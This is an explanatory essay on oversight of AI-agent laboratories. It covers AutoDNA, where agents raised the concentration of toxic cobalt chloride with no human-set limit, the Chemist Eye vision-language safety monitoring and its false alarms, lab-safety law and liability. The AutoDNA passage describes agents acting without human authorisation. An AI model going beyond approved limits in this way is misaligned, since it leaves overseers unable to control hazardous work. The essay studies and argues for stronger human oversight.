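AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves much of the planning and running of experiments to language-model agents. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version with six agents. A user types a request in ordinary language. The agents search the literature, check which reagents are in stock, write a procedure, turn it into code, run it and revise it based on the results.

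In one trial, the user asked for a way to build DNA strands with a high yield in as little time as possible. The agents decided to add a detergent, then to use more cobalt chloride, then more of the enzyme and the DNA building blocks. The yield of each step rose from 93% to 98%. When they shortened the reaction, the yield dipped and they stopped. Wu and colleagues count the lack of a human-defined search space as an advantage, since the agents may try things that experts would overlook. Cobalt chloride is toxic, however, and although the amounts here were tiny, a chemist who wanted to cap the concentration would have had to think of the limit before the agents raised the concentration.

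*Nature* published the finished work on the AutoDNA laboratory in November 2026. According to 江庆龄 (2026), in the China Science Daily report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, the laboratory performed 11,382 hardware operations to store data in DNA and read them back. A person who took five seconds to approve each operation would need nearly 16 hours. The system instead relies on software that checks the programs and tracks the state of the instruments.

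The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks thinks this leaves people too little control. He told a *Nature* reporter that after setting up the operation, "you're not in the loop. You can't keep track of it" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps at which a person authorises the work and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

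Chen's reply seems to concede most of the criticism, because it describes safeguards that the laboratory would need. Turner notes that people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. None of those tasks requires deciding whether an experiment should run. The system tests its code in a simulation, which could catch a command to measure a sample that isn't in the instrument yet. A hazardous procedure with no errors in its code could still pass.

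Authorisation need not slow such a laboratory much. Software could let the agents work freely within ranges that a person has approved, and request approval only for a new ingredient or a value outside those ranges. The DNA synthesis trial would have produced about four requests.

### Cameras that look for accidents

Software can also do some of the monitoring. *Chemist Eye*, from the University of Liverpool, combines ordinary and infrared cameras with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The system checks for people without lab coats, people who may have collapsed, and unusually hot spots. It can warn people through loudspeakers, message staff, and move mobile robots out of the way.

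The researchers tested it on recordings from their laboratory, which has three mobile robots. People posed with and without lab coats, and knelt or lay down to imitate an accident. For safety reasons nobody started a fire, and the temperature threshold for a possible fire was only 55 °C. The table gives the accuracy of two small models that run offline, with the best set of questions for each task.

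| Task | People in the image | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-Phi3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person wearing a lab coat? | One | 84% | 97.5% |
| Is the person wearing a lab coat? | One to three | 86% | 83% |
| Has the person fallen? | One | 88% | 97% |
| Has the person fallen? | One to three | 86% | 90% |

The averages don't show some important errors. In the images with up to three people, LLaVA-Phi3 failed to detect a missing lab coat almost a quarter of the time. It recognised 97% of the simulated falls, but it also reported a fall in 17% of the images without one. It took about 12 seconds per image, so if every positive answer raised an alarm, there could be about 50 false alarms in an hour without a fall. Waiting for several positive answers in a row would probably remove many of these, but it would also delay the response to a real fall.

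To move the robots, the system gives a model a map and prompts it for a position for each robot. With only the map, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3 chose acceptable positions for all three robots in 2 to 6 of every 10 trials. Some answers placed robots close to the fire or at positions that didn't exist. The researchers then used ordinary software to draw safety zones around people and hazards, and gave the models only the positions outside those zones. LLaVA-7B succeeded in 9 or 10 of every 10 trials. LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded in 8 and 10 out of 10 for fires, but only 3 and 5 out of 10 for injured workers.

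The 95% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the best results with the filtered list. Much of the safety in those trials came from the fixed rule that removed the dangerous positions, just as a constraint removes dangerous settings before a planner can choose them. The researchers conclude that these models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions on their own, and that the system should supplement fire alarms and emergency shut-offs.

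A camera also detects an accident only after it has begun. The infrared stations report a hot spot in about 0.3 seconds, but a solvent fire can spread within seconds, probably before a robot could get clear. Hydrogen cyanide doesn't show up on an ordinary camera, and a sealed vial looks much the same as usual shortly before it bursts. A limit on proposals can prevent the dangerous mixture from being made. Cameras are more useful for hazards that these limits can't cover, such as a worker collapsing or a hotplate left on.

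### What the law requires

A laboratory can be legally responsible for an experiment that nobody there reviewed. After Sheri Sangji's death at UCLA, prosecutors charged the university's governing board and the professor who ran the laboratory, although neither had performed the experiment that led to her death. Both cases ended in agreements without a trial.

The main US rule is the laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450. It requires employers whose staff use hazardous chemicals in laboratories to write a chemical hygiene plan, with safe procedures, protective measures and training. The plan must also state which operations need the employer's approval before they start. The employer decides which those are, so a plan could require approval for every new reagent and every temperature above 100 °C, but let a planner run everything else. If a reaction forms a by-product of unknown composition,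 as can happen when a planner explores unfamiliar chemistry, the employer must assume that it is hazardous. The standard protects employees, so a student who isn't on the payroll may fall outside it.

In the EU, the Chemical Agents Directive (98/24/EC) lets employers start a new activity with hazardous chemicals only after they have assessed its risks and put protections in place. It doesn't specify whether every new combination of settings is a new activity. An employer might reasonably assess the whole permitted range once, provided the assessment covers the most dangerous combination in that range.

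ISO 10218 is a voluntary safety standard for industrial robots, which makers of laboratory robot arms may also follow. It covers how manufacturers and installers should assess a robot's risks, stop it and keep people clear of its movements. It limits the arm to 250 mm per second while someone operates it with hand controls in reduced-speed manual mode. The standard applies to how an arm moves a vial and has little bearing on whether the contents should be heated.

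The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027 and places its main duties on manufacturers, including universities that build machines for their own use. The regulation covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", such as software that keeps learning. These systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must store data each time it makes a decision, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by a farm machinery association. An outside body must also assess safety components that learn.

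The strictest of these requirements probably don't apply to an ordinary planner. According to a UK government explanation included in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, AI in machinery counts as high-risk only if the machine belongs to a category that requires outside assessment and the AI either acts as a safety component or could endanger people if it fails. AI that only optimises performance or automates work doesn't qualify. A planner that looks for higher yields fits that description, although someone could argue that its failure endangers people.

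A learned model that certifies settings as safe, like the one in SafeOpt, may face stricter legal requirements than the planner it restrains if a manufacturer sells it as protection. A fixed rule such as *T* + 111*c* ≤ 120 does not evolve, which is another practical reason to prefer one where the chemistry allows it.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements must apply from 2 August 2028. The UK government expects few current machines to meet the high-risk definition.

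The EU Machinery Regulation exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". The older Machinery Directive has the same exemption, and the European Commission's guide to that directive limits it to equipment that a laboratory will stop using when a particular project ends. A rig built for one project might therefore be exempt, but a platform that serves many projects for years probably isn't.

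None of these rules requires anyone to approve a planner's individual choices. Employers' duties cover the resulting work, whether a person or the planner chose it, while the robot and machinery rules mostly cover the equipment.

### When a remote user's experiment injures someone

Suppose a chemist sends an experiment to a shared laboratory in another city, the laboratory's software accepts it, and a vial bursts and injures a technician. Who pays depends on the country's general law and the facts of the case, because no rule written specifically for self-driving laboratories covers liability.

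The host laboratory employs the technician and has a duty to provide a safe workplace, even when a customer or a planner chose the temperature. In most US states, workers' compensation pays an injured employee without proof of fault, and in return the employee usually can't sue the employer for negligence.

The technician may still be able to sue the remote chemist. The outcome would depend largely on what the chemist knew and disclosed. A chemist who concealed that a reagent was explosive would be in a much weaker position than one who described it accurately and relied on the host's checks. If the chemist had approved an AI agent's plan without reading it, a court might well ask whether a careful chemist would have done the same. The agent can't be liable, because software is not a legal person.

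The supplier of the software or equipment may be liable too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so who pays for a wrecked spectrometer would normally depend on the contract and national law. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include optimisation code that an academic group has published.

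A contract between the host and the user can settle who pays for damage, but it generally can't take away the technician's own rights. It can also state who must disclose hazards, who may change a limit and who can authorise an exception. To apply those terms after an accident, both sides need a record of the original proposal, the version of the limits the software applied, any changes the host made, and what the approver saw on screen.
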